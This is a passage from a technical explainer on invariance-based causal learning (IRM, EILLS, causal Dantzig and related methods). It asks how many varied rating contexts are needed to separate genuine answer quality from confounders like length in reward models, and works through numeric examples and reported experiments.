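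Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three objective and six confounder dimensions. A classifier using only the objective features could reach 71.9% accuracy, and one using the confounders could reach 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six contexts, IRM generally behaved like ordinary training and failed badly when the researchers reversed that relation. With more than six, it performed nearly as well as the best objective-only rule, and it occasionally did so with exactly six. Even with enough contexts, training was unstable, and IRM often converged to the ordinary solution unless the researchers tuned its settings carefully.

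The threshold grows with K, which is discouraging for reward models. If 200 independent features of an answer could correlate with approval, developers would need 201 suitably varied groups of raters or types of task. Rosenfeld and colleagues say it is perhaps unlikely that there will be more contexts than confounder dimensions, and their guarantee covers only linear mixtures.

### Getting more out of each context

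The lower bound applies to IRM's training objective, which compares only the best prediction rules. Methods that use other information from the same contexts, such as the average and spread of the features at each rating, can need fewer contexts, but they require stronger assumptions about what stays the same.

In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) compute the mean of the measured features over all approved answers in each context. In the model just described, the objective part of this mean is the same in every context, so the means differ only in the confounder directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which points vary, recovers the span of those directions. The researchers then remove that span and fit an ordinary classifier to what is left.

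This method still takes K + 1 contexts because it relies on the same projection argument. Its advantages over IRM are that the search cannot get stuck at a poor solution and the proof needs no condition on the variances. But it requires the objective features to have the same average among approved answers in every context. If approved answers are more helpful on an expert forum than on a beginners' forum, helpfulness shows up in the differences between contexts, and the method removes it. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem allows such shifts.

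More rating categories can reduce the count. With k categories, each pair of contexts gives k differences instead of one. Wang and colleagues prove that K/k (rounded up) + 1 contexts are enough, provided the differences point in different directions for different categories. On a five-point scale, for example, if average length rises in proportion to the rating, with a slope that depends on the context, all five differences are parallel and the extra categories don't reduce the count. Two labels whose means are exact opposites also give parallel differences, so the two-label case still needs K + 1 contexts.

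Their formal assumption is slightly too weak for this result. It requires the category means to span enough dimensions, but the proof uses differences between contexts. Two identical contexts with five categories can satisfy the assumption as written for K = 5, but comparing them can't show what varies.

A second version of the method compares spreads, and needs only two contexts. Given the label, the measured features have covariance σ_c²AAᵀ + σₑ²BBᵀ, where A and B now describe how the objective features and the confounders enter the measurements. Subtracting one context's covariance from another's leaves

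(σ₁² − σ₂²)BBᵀ,

and this one matrix contains every confounder direction. Two contexts are enough because the model gives all confounders a common variance, so a single change in it exposes all of them at once. If the spread of length changed and the spread of tone did not, the difference would reveal only length. In the example with equal variances it would reveal nothing, however many contexts we added. The spread of the objective features must also stay fixed, or the method may mistake them for confounders.

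*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows the confounders in each context to have their own variances and correlations. Its method divides the contexts into small groups. The first round finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariance, given the label, is the same in every context of the first group, and discards the rest. The next round repeats the search on the remaining combinations with a new group, because a confounder that happens to match across one group is unlikely to match across another.

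Each round roughly halves the number of confounder dimensions, or better, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of K. The number of contexts per round is constant apart from further logarithmic factors. Going from 32 to 64 confounder dimensions therefore adds about one round, whereas IRM would need 32 more contexts.

This result assumes that the contexts differ randomly. Each context's confounder covariance can start as anything, even something an adversary chose, but it must then receive an independent random perturbation in every direction. Rater groups that share a language, instructions and an employer may well not meet this assumption. As with Wang and colleagues' methods, the objective features must also have the same distribution given the label in every context.

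Chen and colleagues also show that the random perturbation does not prevent IRM from failing. With up to K contexts and independent means, some confounder feature still has the same best weight in every context, and ordinary training can do worse than chance when the confounders reverse. The reduction in contexts therefore comes from using the covariances. They say a simple algorithm would need only a constant number of contexts under their assumption, but they consider it too brittle to use on other data.

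Recovering all d hidden factors in a causal model, together with the causal links between them, is a more ambitious goal, but it can also take only a logarithmic number of contexts. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that about log d contexts are enough when each one alters several unknown factors at once. The number of contexts must grow at least this fast for any method, even one that observes the factors directly. One way to understand the logarithm is that each factor can have its own pattern of "altered" and "unaltered" across the contexts, and ten contexts allow 1,024 patterns. The theorem recovers the factors only up to their scale and order, so someone still has to work out which one is helpfulness.

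The table compares the counts for five objective and five confounder dimensions.

| Result | Contexts needed | With five and five | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues, invariant predictors | More than d − r + d/r | 8 | Linear general position |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM | K + 1 | 6 | Confounder means differ in K independent directions, and training reaches the optimum |
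| Wang and colleagues, class means | K + 1 | 6 | Objective features have the same mean, given the label, everywhere |
| Wang and colleagues, k categories | K/k, rounded up, plus 1 | 2 if k = 5 | Categories shift in different directions |
| Wang and colleagues, covariances | 2 | 2 | All confounders change their spread together, and objective features keep theirs |
| Chen and colleagues, feature matching | Of order log K | No explicit figure | Random perturbation of every confounder covariance |

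### Tests on small linear problems

The most direct experimental check is *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) designed three small problems, each with a plain version and a version that mixes the features by a random rotation. The standard setting has five objective dimensions, five confounder dimensions, three contexts and 10,000 examples per context. They compared ordinary training, IRM and two other invariance methods with an "oracle" trained on data in which they had shuffled the confounders to remove any information they carried. At test time they shuffled the confounders for every method.

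One of Aubin and colleagues' problems closely resembles Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, with a different random confounder mean in each context. With three contexts, IRM was wrong 48% to 49% of the time, about as often as random guessing, while the oracle made almost no errors. When Aubin and colleagues varied the number of contexts from two to ten, IRM came close to the oracle at around six, as the K + 1 threshold predicts. ANDMask, which updates weights only where the contexts mostly agree on the direction of change, also came close at around six, but it failed again once the features were mixed.

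By contrast, three contexts were nearly enough in a regression problem with five confounder dimensions. This problem is a larger version of Arjovsky and colleagues' example with a cause and a by-product, in which the contexts differ only in one variance. In the first context, the mean squared error was 1.62 for ordinary training, 0.20 for IRM and 0.05 for the oracle. Adding more confounder dimensions did not hurt IRM. The K + 1 threshold therefore applies to confounders whose links to the target can vary freely in K directions, not to every linear problem with K confounders.

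The remaining problem imitates pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. With three contexts, every method except the oracle was wrong at least 40% of the time. The objective features are a hundred times smaller than the confounders, so a rule that uses them needs very large weights, which are hard to reach with gradient-based training.

Wang and colleagues later ran their methods on the same tests. On the cow and camel problem, subspace recovery matched the oracle with only a few contexts, so the earlier methods had failed even though the contexts contained enough information. On the problem with random confounder means, the class-mean method matched the oracle with six or more contexts, while IRM needed more than six. The covariance method matched it with two or more, but only after they changed the problem so that the confounders' variance differed between contexts.

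## When are two contexts enough?

Some theorems require only two contexts, regardless of the number of features. The K + 1 threshold applies to mixed features, where a learner can build any combination of the columns it sees. If helpfulness, length and tone each have their own column, the learner can be restricted to choosing which columns to use. The list of candidates is then finite, and one new context can rule out all the wrong ones at once.

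In the earlier example, where approval went along with length in context A and with tone in context B, a learner that builds its own features could rely on the sum of the two. A method that selects columns can use the sum only by fitting a separate weight to each column. It can use length, tone or both, with or without helpfulness, but the best weights for each of these choices differ between A and B, so two contexts are enough for this method.

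This works only because B changes both confounders. If tone had been equally correlated with approval in A and B, its best weight would have been the same in both, and tone would have looked like part of the objective.

### A condition on sets of features

Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), the method of Fan and colleagues, selects columns in this way. It uses the invariance model, but requires only that the noise averages zero given the true features, so the amount of noise may differ between contexts. EILLS looks for the weights β that minimise

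R(β) + γ·J(β),

where R is the mean squared error averaged over contexts, and γ sets the strength of the penalty J. For every feature with a non-zero weight, J takes the average product of that feature and the rule's errors in each context, squares it and adds up the results. J is zero only if the rule is the best linear one for its features in every context. A rule with no features also has a J of zero, so the method needs R to favour accurate rules.

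Fan and colleagues call a feature a *pooled spurious variable* if its correlations with the noise do not cancel when we add them up over contexts. If they do cancel for every feature, ordinary regression on the merged data already gives the right weights. Otherwise EILLS relies on the identification condition given earlier, that every set containing such a variable has a best linear rule that differs between some two contexts. When it holds and γ is large enough, the true weights are the only minimiser. (How large γ must be depends on the ratio of the bias to its variation between contexts, which matters most when data are limited.)

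The condition doesn't specify a number of contexts, so two can satisfy it however many features there are, though one never can. For any wrong weights that use at least one false feature, Fan and colleagues construct a distribution that meets all their assumptions and makes those weights the best possible predictor.

The condition is nearly minimal for methods that use only linear information. Suppose it fails, so that some set with a spurious variable has the same best linear rule in every context, and suppose all the variables are jointly normal. The best linear rule is then the best rule of any kind, and its errors average zero whatever values the features take. The wrong set therefore meets all the model's requirements for the true one, and the two can't be told apart with any amount of data. If the variables are not normal, a method can look for further differences. For example, Fan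 and colleagues suggest checking whether a rule's errors also correlate with the squares of its features.

"Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares" tests its method, EILLS, in a simulation with two contexts and twelve features. Three features were causes of the target, and three others were spurious variables in the merged data. Only two features were generated differently in the two contexts, but those differences also affected the variables that depended on them. Ordinary regression on the merged data estimated the weights with a squared error that stayed near 4 as the sample grew. The error for EILLS was about 0.1 with 200 observations per context. Invariant causal prediction failed to select the true causes even with 1,000 observations per context.

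### Very different contexts with the same slope

Two contexts can differ greatly and still violate the condition. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the cause X₁ has variance 0.5, the target Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 0.5, and the confounder is

X₂ = s·Y + noise of variance 1.

We can read X₁ as helpfulness, Y as the rating and X₂ as length. Let s be 2 in one context and ½ in the other, so that length depends on the rating four times as strongly in the first context as in the second.

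The variance of Y is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The average product of X₂ and Y is therefore s, and the variance of X₂ is s² + 1. The best slope for predicting Y from X₂ alone is

s/(s² + 1),

which is 2/5 = 0.4 in the first context and 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 in the second. The same thing happens whenever the two values of s multiply to 1. The variance of Y that X₂ leaves unexplained is 1/(s² + 1), or 0.2 in the first context and 0.8 in the second.

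| Features used | Best weights, s = 2 | Best weights, s = ½ | Leftover variance, s = 2 | Leftover variance, s = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.89 and 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

Using both features gives weights that change between the two contexts, so that choice fails the test. But X₂ alone passes, as does X₁ alone. The two are also equally accurate, since the leftover variance averages 0.5 over the two contexts for each. The EILLS objective therefore has two equally good solutions, one that rewards only helpfulness and one that rewards only length.

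The leftover variances do separate them. Peters and colleagues assume the same noise distribution in every context, so their tests require equal leftover variances as well as equal slopes. A method with this assumption can reject X₂, whose leftover variances are 0.2 and 0.8, and keep X₁. EILLS allows the noise to vary between contexts, so it can't rule out that length causes the rating and ratings are noisier in the second context.

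If we assume constant noise but one group of raters is less consistent than another, the true cause will also have unequal leftover variances, and the test will reject it. Adding a third context is safer. One with s = 1, for example, would give a slope on X₂ of 0.5 instead of 0.4. An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie is hard to detect because changing s from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the slope only from 0.4 to 0.405.

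### Hidden confounding and additive changes

Both EILLS and the basic form of invariant causal prediction fail if something unmeasured affects both a true feature and the rating. Suppose careful writers produce more helpful answers, raters also reward care directly, and nobody measures care. Let helpfulness be care plus other variation, and let the rating be helpfulness plus care plus noise, so the true weight on helpfulness is 1. Care has variance 1 in both contexts, while the other variation has variance 1 in context A and 4 in context B.

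The average square of helpfulness is then 2 in A and 5 in B, and the average product of helpfulness and the rating is 3 in A and 6 in B. The regression slopes are therefore 3/2 = 1.5 in A and 6/5 = 1.2 in B. Neither slope equals 1. Because they differ, a method that looks for constant slopes would reject helpfulness.

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, recover the right weight by restricting how contexts may differ. They assume *additive interventions*: every link between variables keeps its strength, and a new context only adds shifts or extra variation to the features. These additions must be uncorrelated with the original noise and must not act directly on the rating. They can't then change how the features correlate with the rating's noise, so the true weights β satisfy

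E[Xₑ(Yₑ − β·Xₑ)] = the same vector in every context e.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this *inner-product invariance*. Subtracting one context from another cancels the unknown vector, which removes the hidden confounding and leaves the shared weights. In the example, the average product and the average square both rise by 3, so the weight is 3/3 = 1. In the additive reward model, by contrast, subtraction removed the shared objective and left the confounders.

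With p features, the subtraction gives

Z = G·β,

where Z holds the p differences in the average products of features and rating, and the p × p matrix G holds the differences in the average products among the features. These are p equations in p unknowns, so two contexts determine all the weights whenever G is invertible. Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated the example above with two more features, both consequences of the rating. With 1,000 observations per context, they estimated a weight of 1.00 for the cause and −0.04 and 0.03 for the consequences, whose true weights are zero.

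Causal Dantzig needs fewer contexts than the K + 1 threshold because it assumes more about what changes between them. If we replace the features with an equal number of independent linear mixtures, the fitted rule gives each answer the same score as before. The method also works when the features are measured with error, as long as the errors are independent and have the same distribution in every context. This helps with a quality like helpfulness, because random measurement error makes ordinary regression underestimate its weight.

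Causal Dantzig can give wrong weights when the assumption about additive changes is false. In the example with s = 2 and s = ½, the strength of a link changes, which violates the assumption. G is still invertible, and causal Dantzig returns weights of 2 on X₁ and 0 on X₂. The weight on the confounder is correct, but the weight on the cause is twice its true value, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

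G is invertible only if the contexts disturb enough features. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, when one context is undisturbed and the disturbances within each other context are not redundant, the weights are identifiable if and only if every feature is disturbed in at least one context. They call this a rather strong condition when there are many features. If it fails, many sets of weights solve the equations, but each has the same distribution of errors in any new context that disturbs only features the training contexts already disturbed. A developer could still use any of these sets of weights if deployment changes only those features.

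### Matching the size of the errors

*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also assumes additive interventions and allows hidden confounding. It looks for weights b whose mean squared error is the same in every context, rather than comparing average products. The true weights β have this property, and the question is when they are the only weights that do.

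Let Dₑ be the matrix of average products of the disturbances that context e adds to the features. The mean squared error of b in context e is

σ² + 2h·v + v·(H + Dₑ)v,

where v is a one-to-one linear transformation of b − β, so it is zero only when b is correct. The quantities σ², h and H are the same everywhere. If b has equal errors in all contexts, v·Dₑv must therefore be equal in all of them.

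Their Condition 2a requires two separate groups of contexts such that some weighted average of the Dₑ in one group exceeds some weighted average in the other in every direction. The difference between these averages, M, therefore satisfies v·Mv > 0 for every non-zero v. If v·Dₑv is the same in all contexts, v·Mv is zero, so v must be zero and b must be correct. The analyst doesn't need to know the groups or the weights, only that they exist.

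Condition 2b requires some weighted average of all the Dₑ to exceed their simple average in every direction. Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to condition 2a. Condition 2b also gives a measure of diversity, the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted average minus the simple average. This is the smallest margin by which the weighted average exceeds the simple average in any direction.

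Two contexts satisfy both conditions if one disturbs the features more than the other in every direction. The table shows some cases with three features and independent disturbances. Each triple lists the variances that one context adds to the three features.

| Contexts | Do equal errors identify the weights? | Do equal inner products? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) | No | No |
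| (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) | No | Yes |
| (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3), (1, 1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | No | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | Yes | Yes |

In the case with (3, 3, 0), no context exceeds another in every direction, but the average of the first two is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which exceeds the third. The contexts (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) disturb each feature once, but the conditions fail. If v is (1, 1, 1), v·Dₑv equals 1 in all three contexts, so a wrong rule has the same error in each. Adding an undisturbed context solves the problem, because v·Dₑv is 0 there.

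Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that Condition 2b is necessary as well as sufficient when each context disturbs at most one feature. It is necessary only for methods that rely on equal errors. Inner-product invariance is a stricter test of a wrong rule because it requires the whole vector Dₑv to be the same in every context. In the failing case with three contexts, the vectors for v = (1, 1, 1) are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the test rejects the rule.

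Wang, Hu and colleagues describe the assumptions of causal Dantzig as stronger than their own. This is fair for a version that compares a single pair of contexts, since there may be no single pair that disturbs every feature. But comparing inner products across all contexts identifies the weights whenever Condition 2b holds, and in some cases where it doesn't.

Wang, Hu and colleagues build on these conditions with a method called *negative-weight distributionally robust optimisation*. It minimises the largest error in any context plus a penalty on the gap between the largest error and the average. (An equivalent form gives some contexts negative weights, hence the name.) As the penalty grows, the errors must become equal. The problem is not convex, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution, but under Condition 2b every stopping point is close to the true weights if the penalty is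 strong enough. The method avoids searching through subsets of features. In a test with a 30-minute limit, invariant causal prediction ran out of time at 20 features and EILLS at 25, although EILLS was more accurate when it finished.

### Broad changes and single changes

The number of contexts needed can depend on how many features each context alters. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear models with normal noise and no hidden confounding. If a new context rescales or shifts the noise in every feature by independent random amounts, that context and an undisturbed one are enough to identify all the causes. If each context alters a single feature, their theorem assumes at least one such context per feature, plus the undisturbed one. For 50 features, that is at least 51 contexts instead of two.

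De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments*, draw the same contrast for a related problem, estimating the effect of a treatment when some measured features are consequences of the treatment and would bias the estimate. Their method requires any set of features with the same prediction rule in every context to predict as well as the full set of direct causes. They call this requirement relatively strict and note that two contexts can satisfy it if many features change at once, but that the number of contexts must grow in proportion to the number of features if each context changes only one.

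If each context disturbs only one of p features, the minimum number of contexts that can satisfy Condition 2b is p + 1. With p contexts that each disturb a different feature, every weighted average is at or below the simple average for at least one feature, so the condition fails.

A developer could make a broad change by moving to a new website, where answers may differ in length, tone and formatting all at once. But the new website may also attract raters with different standards, and all these theorems assume that the change of context does not directly alter how ratings arise. Asking the same writers for longer answers, and having the same raters judge those answers, is less likely to violate this assumption. However, it changes little besides length, so the developer would need a similar experiment for every other feature that might matter.

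Changing each feature once can still fail to identify the causes if the changes are badly chosen. In a counterexample from Peters and colleagues, the target is X₂ + X₃ plus noise, where X₃ is −X₂ plus noise. One context leaves both features unchanged, another fixes X₂ at its usual average of zero, and a third fixes X₃ at zero. If the noise in the two features has the same distribution, the target has the same distribution in all three contexts. A rule with no features then passes every test, and the procedure returns no causes.

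A single change can be enough if it alters the right feature. Suppose one cause of the rating is directly affected by all the other causes and affects none of them. Peters and colleagues show that a context that alters only this feature identifies every cause, unless the model's weights take coincidental values. Altering a consequence of the rating only rules out that feature as a cause, and altering a feature unrelated to all the others reveals nothing.

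Wang, Hu and colleagues found another exception, in which it is enough to disturb the direct consequences of the rating, provided there is no hidden confounding and the disturbances to these consequences are uncorrelated with those to other features. Requiring equal errors then eliminates every rule that gains accuracy from the consequences. Other rules still have equal errors, but the true weights have the lowest error among them, so the method can find the true weights.

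They tested this with four features, one of them directly caused by the target, and two contexts with 10,000 observations each. When the second context disturbed only that feature, or disturbed the other features very weakly, causal Dantzig gave inaccurate weights, while their method's weights stayed close to the true values. Both methods were accurate when the second context disturbed all four features strongly.

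## How much must the contexts differ, given limited data and computing power?

Identifiability theorems assume unlimited data, so a tiny difference between contexts counts as much as a large one. In a limited sample, random error can hide a small difference, so a developer needs more data when the contexts are more alike. Even with enough data, finding the right features can take too much computing time.

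### Measuring the weakest direction

In the model of Zhou and colleagues, each confounder equals the rating times a link μ, plus noise. They measure how far the contexts differ with a *separation parameter*, γ. (EILLS has a γ too, but that one sets the strength of a penalty.) To calculate it, take all answers with the same objective features x, and let m(e, j, x) be the average value of confounder j among those answers in context e. Then

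γ² = E[ maxⱼ (maxₑ m(e, j, X) − minₑ m(e, j, X))² ].

The inner bracket is the gap between the highest and lowest averages for one confounder. The formula takes the largest gap among the confounders, squares it and averages the result over all answers. Under Zhou and colleagues' scaling, γ is the largest gap between contexts in any one link. If length has links of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 in three contexts, and no other link varies as much, γ is 0.8. If γ is zero in this model, no amount of data can reveal the confounders.

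Because γ depends only on the confounder that varies most, it gives no information about the others. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use an *environment-difference matrix*,

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ,

where μₑ lists the links of all the confounders in context e, and the sum runs over every pair of contexts. For any direction v of length one, v·Fv adds up the squared changes in the link along v. The smallest eigenvalue of F is the lowest value this sum takes in any direction, so it measures how well the contexts expose the best-hidden combination of confounders.

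The table shows four sets of three contexts. Each pair of numbers gives the links of length and tone in one context.

| Links in the three contexts | γ | Rows of F | Eigenvalues of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) | 2 | (6, 0) and (0, 0) | 6 and 0 |
| (0, 0), (1, 0.1), (2, 0) | 2 | (6, 0) and (0, 0.02) | 6 and 0.02 |
| (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) | 2 | (6, 6) and (6, 6) | 12 and 0 |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 3 and 1 |

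With links of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the pairwise differences between contexts are 1, 2 and 1 for length and zero for tone. The squared differences add up to 6 for length and 0 for tone, so the large shift in length does not help expose tone.

The set with (1, 1) and (2, 2) is easier to misjudge. Length and tone always vary together, so the combination "length minus tone" has a link of zero in every context, and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. A developer who checked each feature separately would miss this, because both vary a lot. The last set has half the γ of the others, but it is the only one that exposes every direction well.

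F is a sum over pairs of contexts, so listing every context twice would quadruple it without adding any variety. Its eigenvalues are therefore comparable only between sets with the same number of contexts.

### The critical sample size

Suppose there are d measured features, k dimensions of which belong to the objective, and m contexts with n observations each. Zhou and colleagues define a critical sample size per context,

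n* = C · k(d − k) / (m·γ²),

where C depends on the noise, on how strongly the features correlate, and on how the smallest eigenvalue of F compares with γ². The product k(d − k) counts the free numbers needed to specify which k-dimensional part of the data is the objective.

If n is less than half of n*, every method has some case in which its expected error stays above a fixed constant. If n is more than twice n*, some method has an expected squared error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(n·m·γ²), which shrinks with more data.

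With five objective and five confounder dimensions, k(d − k) is 25. If there are six contexts and C is, for illustration, 100, the critical size is about 417 observations per context when γ is 1, 1,667 when γ is 0.5, and 41,700 when γ is 0.1. γ is squared because of ordinary sampling error. The error of an average over n observations shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many observations.

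Going from six contexts to twelve halves n*, but the total data across contexts stays the same. Once the contexts cover every direction, adding more helps only by supplying more data, unless the new contexts also differ more.

The formula assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least a fixed fraction of γ². Otherwise γ can be badly misleading. If γ alone determined how much data is needed, the contexts with the link of 0.1 for tone would need a quarter as much as the last set in the table. But Zhou and colleagues note that the eigenvalue controls the error in general, and by that measure those contexts need fifty times as much as the last set.

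The theorem also assumes that the problem is well behaved near the right answer. The proof gives no derivation for a central step, which is that the data implied by two nearby candidates differ in proportion to γ². C is also unknown in practice, so the formula is more useful for comparing two data collection plans than for predicting how many ratings either would need.

Real data can be more expensive than the formula suggests, because it assumes normal distributions. Rathod, Belsare and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Causal Identification with Temporal Heterogeneity*, study a related problem, recovering a network of causes from changes in variance between contexts. They let the noise follow Student's t-distribution, which produces more extreme values than the normal distribution when its parameter ν is low. Methods based on covariances then need

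1 + 3/(ν − 4)

times as much data, which is 1.5 times as much when ν is 10 and four times as much when ν is 5. If a few answers are enormously long, comparisons of how length varies could suffer in the same way.

Rathod and colleagues also find that variation over time can make up for contexts that are too similar. If the contexts expose only r of d directions at any one moment, covering all d takes at least d/r moments, rounded up. With ten variables and three directions exposed at a time, it would take at least four moments, and more if the same directions keep recurring.

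### Strong confounders that barely vary

Small differences between contexts are most of a problem when the confounder is strong. Fan and colleagues measure this with a ratio, b/d̄, computed for each set of features that includes a spurious one. Here b is the squared size of the features' average correlation with the noise across contexts, which is the bias that remains after merging the data. The denominator, d̄, is the average squared distance between each context's best weights and the mean of those weights, which measures how much the bias varies. EILLS finds the true weights if its penalty is stronger than a threshold proportional to the largest b/d̄ over all such sets.

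They illustrate the ratio with cows on grass and camels on sand. If the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs in one context and 60% in the other, they expect a reasonable threshold. With 51% and 53%, they expect a moderate one. With 90% and 89%, the threshold is much larger, and the method needs more data both to select the right features and to estimate their weights.

The 51% and 53% case is not the worst, although its two contexts hardly differ, as a rough calculation shows. At a match rate of 50% the background would be uninformative, so we can treat the excess over 50 as the bias. For 90% and 60%, the biases are 40 and 10. Their mean is 25 and each lies 15 from it, so the squared ratio of mean to distance is about 2.8. That squared ratio is 4 for 51% and 53%, and about 6,200 for 90% and 89%, where the bias is large and hardly changes between contexts.

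The largest ratio can come from an unexpected set of features. In the earlier example, X₁ causes the rating Y, and the confounder X₂ equals s·Y plus noise. These are the values of b/d̄ for several pairs of contexts.

| Values of s in the two contexts | Ratio for X₂ alone | Ratio for X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 56 | 9.1 |
| 2 and 0.6 | 997 | 6.2 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 118,000 | 410 |
| 2 and 0.5 | Infinite | 4.9 |

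The values s = 2 and s = 0.6 are almost three times as far apart as s = 1 and s = 0.5, which helps to reject the rule that uses both features. But the best slope on X₂ alone is 0.40 in one context and 0.44 in the other, so the rule that uses only X₂ looks nearly invariant and the threshold is much higher. The pair s = 2 and s = 0.5 gives the exact tie described earlier, which no penalty can break.

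Fan and colleagues' bound on the error in the weights grows in proportion to the penalty. If the average bias stays the same and its variation halves, b/d̄ quadruples, so the bound requires about sixteen times as much data for the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' formula requires only four times as much. The larger figure comes from an upper bound on the error, so the amount of data actually needed may rise more slowly.

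Confounders that are weak in every context are also hard to exclude. If a feature's correlation with the noise is never above ε, the number of observations per context needed to exclude it reliably grows roughly as p/ε·(1/(m·ε) + 1), for p features and m contexts. With two contexts and an ε of 0.01, that is 5,100 times p, up to a constant. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimated weights can be accurate with far fewer observations, even if the method fails to exclude the weak confounder. Such a small error hardly matters for prediction, but it may matter more in a reward model, because training a language model for high reward can amplify a small weight on a confounder such as length.

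### Experiments on variety and sample size

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of diversity on simulated data. Their standard setting has four contexts and 20 features, four of which belong to the objective. The score is the share of selected features that are among those four, averaged over ten runs.

| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Samples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
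| Objective features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Picking four of 20 features at random would give an average score of 0.20, so in the standard setting the method did no better than chance when γ was 0.1. But the table doesn't show that increasing diversity helps more than adding data, because the two increases weren't comparable. According to the formula, raising γ sixfold has the same effect as collecting 36 times as much data, while the sample size grew only tenfold, from a starting point where the method already scored 0.70.

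The experiment doesn't directly test the formula either. With 16 confounders and four contexts, F has rank at most three, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero and the formula's main condition fails. Selection could still succeed because each feature had its own column, as in the theorems that need only two contexts.

They also used three sets of images. ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits coloured so that colour correlates with the label, and Zhou and colleagues controlled diversity by changing how much that correlation differed between training contexts. In CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the confounder was whether the person was male. In Waterbirds, the task was to recognise the type of bird, and the confounder was the background. The table gives each method's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

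| Images | Method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Ordinary training | 54% | 76% |
| ColoredMNIST | IRM | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 76% | 89% |
| CelebA | IRM | 82% | 90% |
| CelebA | Group-DRO | 85% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 68% | 84% |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74% | 86% |
| Waterbirds | Group-DRO | 79% | 87% |

The ColoredMNIST results are the closest to the theory. With 1,000 images and a γ of 0.4, IRM reached 76% on the worst group, compared with 61% from 2,000 images and a γ of zero. More data also helped. At a γ of 0.4, IRM's overall accuracy under changed colours was ten percentage points lower than that of a model trained on grey images when both had 500 images, and two points lower when both had 2,000.

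However, ordinary training, which makes no use of the differences between contexts, gained 22 points from diversity, while IRM gained 23. IRM was also seven points ahead when γ was zero and the contexts had no differences for it to use. Some of IRM's advantage therefore probably comes from something other than comparing contexts.

For CelebA and Waterbirds, "diversity" is only a proxy for γ. The contexts shared a spurious bias of 0.9 in the low-diversity setting and none in the high-diversity setting. Moving from low to high removes the average bias but doesn't necessarily make the bias vary more. Any method should do better when the confounding disappears, so these results are weak evidence about γ. Ordinary training gained the most, with increases of 13 points on CelebA and 16 on Waterbirds, compared with 6 and 8 for Group-DRO. On Waterbirds, increasing the sample from 1,000 images to at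 least 10,000 raised IRM's worst-group accuracy from 68% to 83%, a larger gain than it got from removing the bias.

### When the search takes too long

Testing every set of features becomes impractical as the number of features grows. There are 4,845 ways to choose four features from 20, about 77 million ways to choose eight from 40, and 1.4 trillion ways to choose 12 from 60. Faster methods take shortcuts, such as adding one feature at a time, and may need more data as a result. In simulations with many decoys that looked almost invariant, Zhou and colleagues found that the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

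The identifiable cases mentioned at the start defeat every fast method, assuming that a certain search problem is hard. Each case starts with a long list of features, a few of which, combined using hidden weights, carry all the information about the rating. It then adds one confounder, whose link to the rating differs between two contexts. The hidden combination of features is identifiable because it is the only one that predicts the rating well without changing between contexts. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve the search problem.

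In this construction, a simple comparison of the contexts exposes the confounder, because its covariance with the rating changes between them. The comparison doesn't help to find the hidden combination, because the original features and the rating have the same distribution in both contexts. The difficulty is in finding the objective at all, and more diverse contexts would not make that easier.

The assumption concerns average cases (randomly generated problems), not just the worst ones. Its motivation is the *planted clique* problem, in which a solver has to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can do this when the group is small enough. But Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from planted clique. They point out that the assumption would be false for a simple linear model with uncorrelated features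 of equal variance, where multiplying each feature by the rating and averaging reveals the hidden weights. The hardness result therefore doesn't apply to every problem covered by their formula for the critical sample size.

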